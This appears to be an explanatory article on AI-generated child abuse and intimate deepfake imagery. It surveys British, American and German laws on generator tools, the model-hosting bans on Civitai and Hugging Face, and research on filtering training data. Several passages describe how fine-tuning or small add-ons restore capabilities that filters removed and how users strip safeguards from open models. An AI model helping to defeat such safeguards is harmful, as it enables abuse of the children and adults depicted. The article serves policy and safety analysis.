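The charge that safety researchers neglect image abuse was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Some of them have made this abuse a large part of their work. Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, told an audience of safety researchers that intimate deepfakes, including those of children, were among the first "truly widespread and truly devastating" effects of AI. He also helped trace sexual video to a few open models. Mai and several of her colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also studies biological and cyber risks.

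There is also a case for specialisation, since an expert on pathogens would be of little use to a hotline and child protection had its own experts long before AI. Kale and colleagues, who work on child safety, want effort in several areas, partly because work on AI CSAM could reduce a growing harm immediately. They do not ask researchers to abandon catastrophic risks.

This is a good defence of individual researchers and campaigners, but a weak one for companies that published image and video generators without taking even the precautions that were legal and fairly cheap.

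## What has documented abuse changed in law, platforms and model building?

Documented abuse has led to new criminal offences, faster removal of images and stricter rules on some hosting sites. In Britain and the United States, most of these measures apply to people who adapt a model for abuse, to sites that carry the results, and to users. They impose few duties on the companies that publish general-purpose image models, although Arkansas can now sue a developer that had no reasonable safeguards.

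### Britain's two offences for image generators

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it was a crime in Britain to make, possess or share AI CSAM, but not to possess a model customised to make it. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says offenders were training ordinary models on abuse images, or on one child's likeness, and selling the customised models to each other. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets.

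Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program, file or online service for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence therefore covers people who fine-tune such a model, pass it on or keep a copy. A website that hosts one avoids liability only if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

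Ministers promise in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act does not exempt developers, but its requirement about purpose has much the same effect for general-purpose models.

In late July 2026, the official text still contained no date for this offence to take effect. Mai and colleagues wrote in November that they knew of no prosecutions in Britain or America under laws against abusive generators.

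The second offence, in section 99 of the Act, took effect on 29 June 2026 and covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults. Someone is guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think they had made, adapted or supplied the tool for that use. This test is broader than the intent requirement that Mai and colleagues attribute to the British offences. Possessing such a tool is not an offence. The maximum sentence is three years, and anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent has a defence.

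A general-purpose model would probably pass this test. A company that advertised sexual images of real people as a selling point would face more legal risk, and the defence gives such a company a reason to add safeguards. But no court has yet decided what "all reasonable steps" means for a model whose users can remove its filters. The police have had little time to use the offence, because the Home Office published its guidance for them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October.

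Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a new duty on platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. In November, ministers announced in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that platforms must remove users as soon as they share CSAM.

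### Permission to test

Parliament also tried to solve the problem that properly testing a model for CSAM can itself be a crime. In November 2025, the House of Lords debated a proposal to let ministers authorise particular testers under strict conditions (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to check models before release.

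The legal basis for this scheme took effect two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* passed. But ministers still have to authorise the testers, and Mai and colleagues wrote in November that the scheme was not yet operational. It will cover non-consensual intimate images as well as child sexual abuse material.

The scheme allows testing but does not require it, and it sets no rules for what must happen after a bad result. A developer could decline to test, or could find that a model readily produces CSAM and still publish it. The scheme removes an obstacle to testing, but it is much weaker than the biological tests that companies have tied to their own release decisions. A bad result might still have some legal effect on tools for adult imagery, because a company that ignored one would find it harder to show that it had taken all reasonable steps.

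### American laws on images, apps and developers

The main federal law, the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to share nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), but not to create or possess them. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act applies regardless of which model someone used, and it imposes no duty on the model's developer.

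State laws mostly punish individuals too. For *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly mention technology companies. The California and New York laws concern websites that carry the images. The Texas law exempts AI developers from an offence aimed at individuals. Only the Tennessee and Arkansas laws are directed at the people who make the technology.

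Tennessee made it a crime to produce, possess or distribute tools designed for making the material. In Arkansas, Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology if someone used the technology to make a deepfake and the company had no reasonable safeguards in place. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudify app nobody had used could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

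The difference matters more for an open model. The developer of a general-purpose image generator did not design it for abuse, so Tennessee's law would probably not apply, but Arkansas's could.

It may be hard to use. The attorney general would have to show which technology produced an image, and Mai and colleagues note that people who share AI images rarely reveal how they made them. Operators of nudify sites usually do not say which model they use. Some developers add hidden watermarks, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether these survive fine-tuning. The state would also have to define a reasonable safeguard for a program that anyone can alter at home.

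Minnesota added another kind of law in May 2026, which forbids the owner of a website or program from letting users undress a real person in a picture. The law does not apply if the user has to contribute substantial technical or artistic skill. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering nudify apps but not the models behind them. The skill exemption supports that reading, since someone who downloads a model on its own usually has to do some work to use it.

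### Could a developer go to prison?

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, published in January 2026, examines this question under German law. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately considered the same hypothetical case, in which someone in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and uses it to make realistic CSAM. They then changed one feature of the case at a time and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

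They concluded that the user would be the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so in a company the person responsible would be its legal representative, not the company itself or an ordinary programmer. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which can include foreseeing the crime and accepting that it may happen, but does not include carelessness.

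Several of their conclusions are uncomfortable for developers of open models.

- A ban on CSAM in the terms of use does not protect the developer, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.
- The safeguards must meet current standards when the user downloads the model, not when the developer first published it. A model from 2022 that is still on offer in 2026 would need the safeguards of 2026.
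- If someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to the last person who did so, because the original developer is further from the crime. The original developer could still be liable in some cases.
- Hosting the model abroad does not guarantee safety, since German law allows prosecution of some CSAM offences committed anywhere.

The team advises developers to offer models through their own servers instead of as downloads, so they can update safeguards and stop misuse. This is one of the few direct arguments against publishing weights that have come from concern about CSAM.

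It is a legal opinion, not a ruling. The team knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and other German lawyers might disagree with it. Its closest precedent is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year.

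German law on CSAM follows a 2011 EU directive, which the European Commission proposed updating in 2024 to cover AI-made material. In 2026, the IWF urged the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. That increase does not show that the new British laws failed, because when the half-year ended, one of the two generator offences was not yet in force and the other had been in force for only days.

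The table shows whom the main laws bind.

| Law | Status | Base-model developer | Fine-tuner | Host or platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence for CSAM generators | No start date by late July 2026 | Only if the model was made for that use | Yes | If it knows and does not act promptly | Yes, for possessing one |
| UK offence for nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would see that purpose | Yes, on the same test | If it knows and does not act promptly | No, but making the images is a separate crime |
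| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platform duty since May 2026 | No | No | Must remove images within 48 hours | Yes, for sharing |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Passed in 2025 | Yes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Probably, on the same terms | Not by this provision | Not by this provision |
| German law on aiding a crime | Existing law, untested on AI | Possibly | More likely | Unclear | Yes, as main offender |

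### What counts as a model made for abuse?

Several of these laws depend on distinguishing a model made for abuse from one that is merely capable of it. A 2025 Texas law is particularly narrow because it prohibits developing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, and almost any developer could point to another purpose.

Sometimes the circumstances settle the matter, for example if someone advertised the model on an abuse forum. Mai and colleagues consider a harder case, where police find an image generator on a seized computer but no prompts or pictures.

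Investigators could try to find out what the maker trained a model on. Researchers have developed tests for whether a particular picture was in a model's training data, but these do not reliably keep false positives low enough for a court. The tests work better on small add-ons trained heavily on a few pictures, as many abusive LoRAs are. Even then, investigators usually have to know which picture or person to look for.

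Running the model would give a more direct answer, but it could create new abuse imagery. One alternative is to feed random noise through the model with the LoRA attached, record the activity inside the network, and use a classifier to check whether that activity resembles the activity produced by known abusive LoRAs. This method can detect a type of material without producing any, but a woman cannot yet use it to find out whether a suspicious file is a model of her. Hosting sites can match known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but they have no equivalent way to identify models of a particular victim.

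Another approach is to ask what the modified model can do that the original could not. This seems fair to fine-tuners, but it gives odd results when the original was already good at making explicit images, because the modification may add little. Two files that are harmless separately can also produce abusive images when combined, so neither is clearly the generator.

Prosecutors might avoid the problem by treating the model itself as an illegal image. Official guidance in Britain and the United States already treats data that someone can convert into a picture as equivalent to the picture. But a model differs from a compressed photograph, because an abuse photograph may have influenced the model without anyone being able to recover it. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tested 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in a model's training data and recovered only 109 near-copies.

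These difficulties mainly concern adapted models. Solving them would help police prosecute fine-tuners and help hosting sites screen uploads, but it would not settle when a company should withhold a general-purpose model.

### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Payment companies seem to have changed Civitai's behaviour after years of documented abuse had failed to. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, the site banned models designed to recreate real people. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

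Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the models and reuploading them to Hugging Face. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Hugging Face's rules prohibited such material, but the site left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. Some models depicted celebrities who were minors in the source pictures.

The re-uploading shows that one site's ban cannot remove models that people have already copied, but not that the ban was useless. An earlier count had found almost 35,000 customised models of real people on public hosting sites, most of them sexual. The two figures cover different collections, but they suggest that many models were not re-uploaded. Casual Civitai users would also have had to find out where the rest were now hosted.

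When Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, many members moved to the site Mr. Deepfakes, which grew to more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 after a company permanently withdrew an essential service and the site lost data. Suppliers can therefore badly damage an abusive site, but cutting off card payments does not stop someone from uploading a free file to another host.

Companies that supply nudify services have also come under pressure. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let people sign in through Google. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures. Together the apps had 705 million downloads, though many people presumably downloaded them for other purposes. Both companies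 removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Many models with suspicious names remain online. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words often used to signal abusive models returned more than 29,000 results, mostly on Civitai. A suggestive name does not prove what a model does, so these are results worth checking rather than a count of abusive models.

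British law now gives a host a stronger reason to check the files it hosts. If Hugging Face learned that a file was a nudification tool under section 99 and left it up for five months, the company could hardly claim to have removed it promptly. This leaves open whether a British court could act against an American company.

### Cleaner data and voluntary promises

The audit of LAION-5B had the clearest direct effect on how people build image models. In August 2024, LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and researchers. Developers who use the replacement avoid training on the photographs at those links. This matters to the people pictured, whether or not it changes what a model can draw.

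The change came two years too late to affect Stable Diffusion 1.x. It is also a limited safeguard for new models, because they can produce CSAM without having been trained on any.

Several AI companies adopted Thorn's safety-by-design principles in April 2024. They promised to look for CSAM in their training data, keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, test their models for the ability to produce abuse imagery, and keep checking after release. The signatories included Stability AI, a leading developer of open image models, and Civitai, the best-known site for customised ones.

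But nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises, and the public evidence on whether companies have kept them is mixed. In 2025 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Virtual Camera, one of the video models whose makers reported no filtering or testing for sexual content. The company may have done this work without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept its promise.

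Civitai banned models of real people a year after it signed Thorn's principles. The two are not fully comparable, because the principles concern children and the ban also covered adults. The immediate pressure on Civitai came from companies that could stop its payments.

### Why filtering works better for biology than for images

Developers can also try to build a model that never learns the dangerous capability. In 2025, two research teams tested this, one on image generators and the other on a language model, and got very different results.

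Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues studied the effect of removing pictures of children from an image model's training data. They found that a filtered model could still draw a child wearing glasses, which they used as a legal stand-in for abuse material. No automatic filter they tried found every child, and the few pictures left were enough for the model to produce the stand-in with only a little more effort. Even after perfect filtering, the model could produce it once someone fine-tuned it on pictures of children. The team concluded that current filters give closed models limited protection and open models none.

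*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) details the biological experiment that Casper described in his talk. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. They used up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 long books. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far longer than models with earlier safeguards, and they did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

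The difference comes mainly from what each model has to learn. An image generator can combine concepts, so deleting every example of abuse from its training data still leaves it with most of what it needs to produce abusive images. A laboratory procedure depends on many specific facts that a small language model cannot work out from general knowledge of English and chemistry. Larger models may be better at filling such gaps, so the result might not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

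It also takes much less material to restore a visual concept. Someone can teach an image model a new face or object with a few pictures, whereas the biological models resisted retraining on a small library's worth of text. Most users lose nothing when specialised biology is removed, but a model that cannot draw children is useless for family scenes, schoolbooks and much else.

Mistakes in a model's output also affect the two kinds of misuse differently. An attempted biological attack may fail if a partly filtered language model makes one important error in its instructions, but an abusive picture can still harm the child it depicts even if a hand or the background is badly drawn.

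The biological filter also had a serious weakness, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not have the right documents. Neither experiment tested the real harm, since one used glasses and the other measured a language model's knowledge rather than success in a laboratory.

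Some filtering can still be useful despite the image result. Cretu and colleagues tested the removal of children, but a developer can instead remove adult sexual content, which restricts ordinary users much less. Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose makers did this, had proportionally fewer sexual variants. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues for such filters on the grounds that they deter casual users. This is compatible with the findings of Cretu and colleagues, who asked whether a determined offender could succeed.

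Developers can also remove some of what a finished model has learned. Most methods are fragile, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes one from 2025 that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. The biological models withstood up to 10,000 steps, but the figures are not directly comparable because the models and training data were so different.
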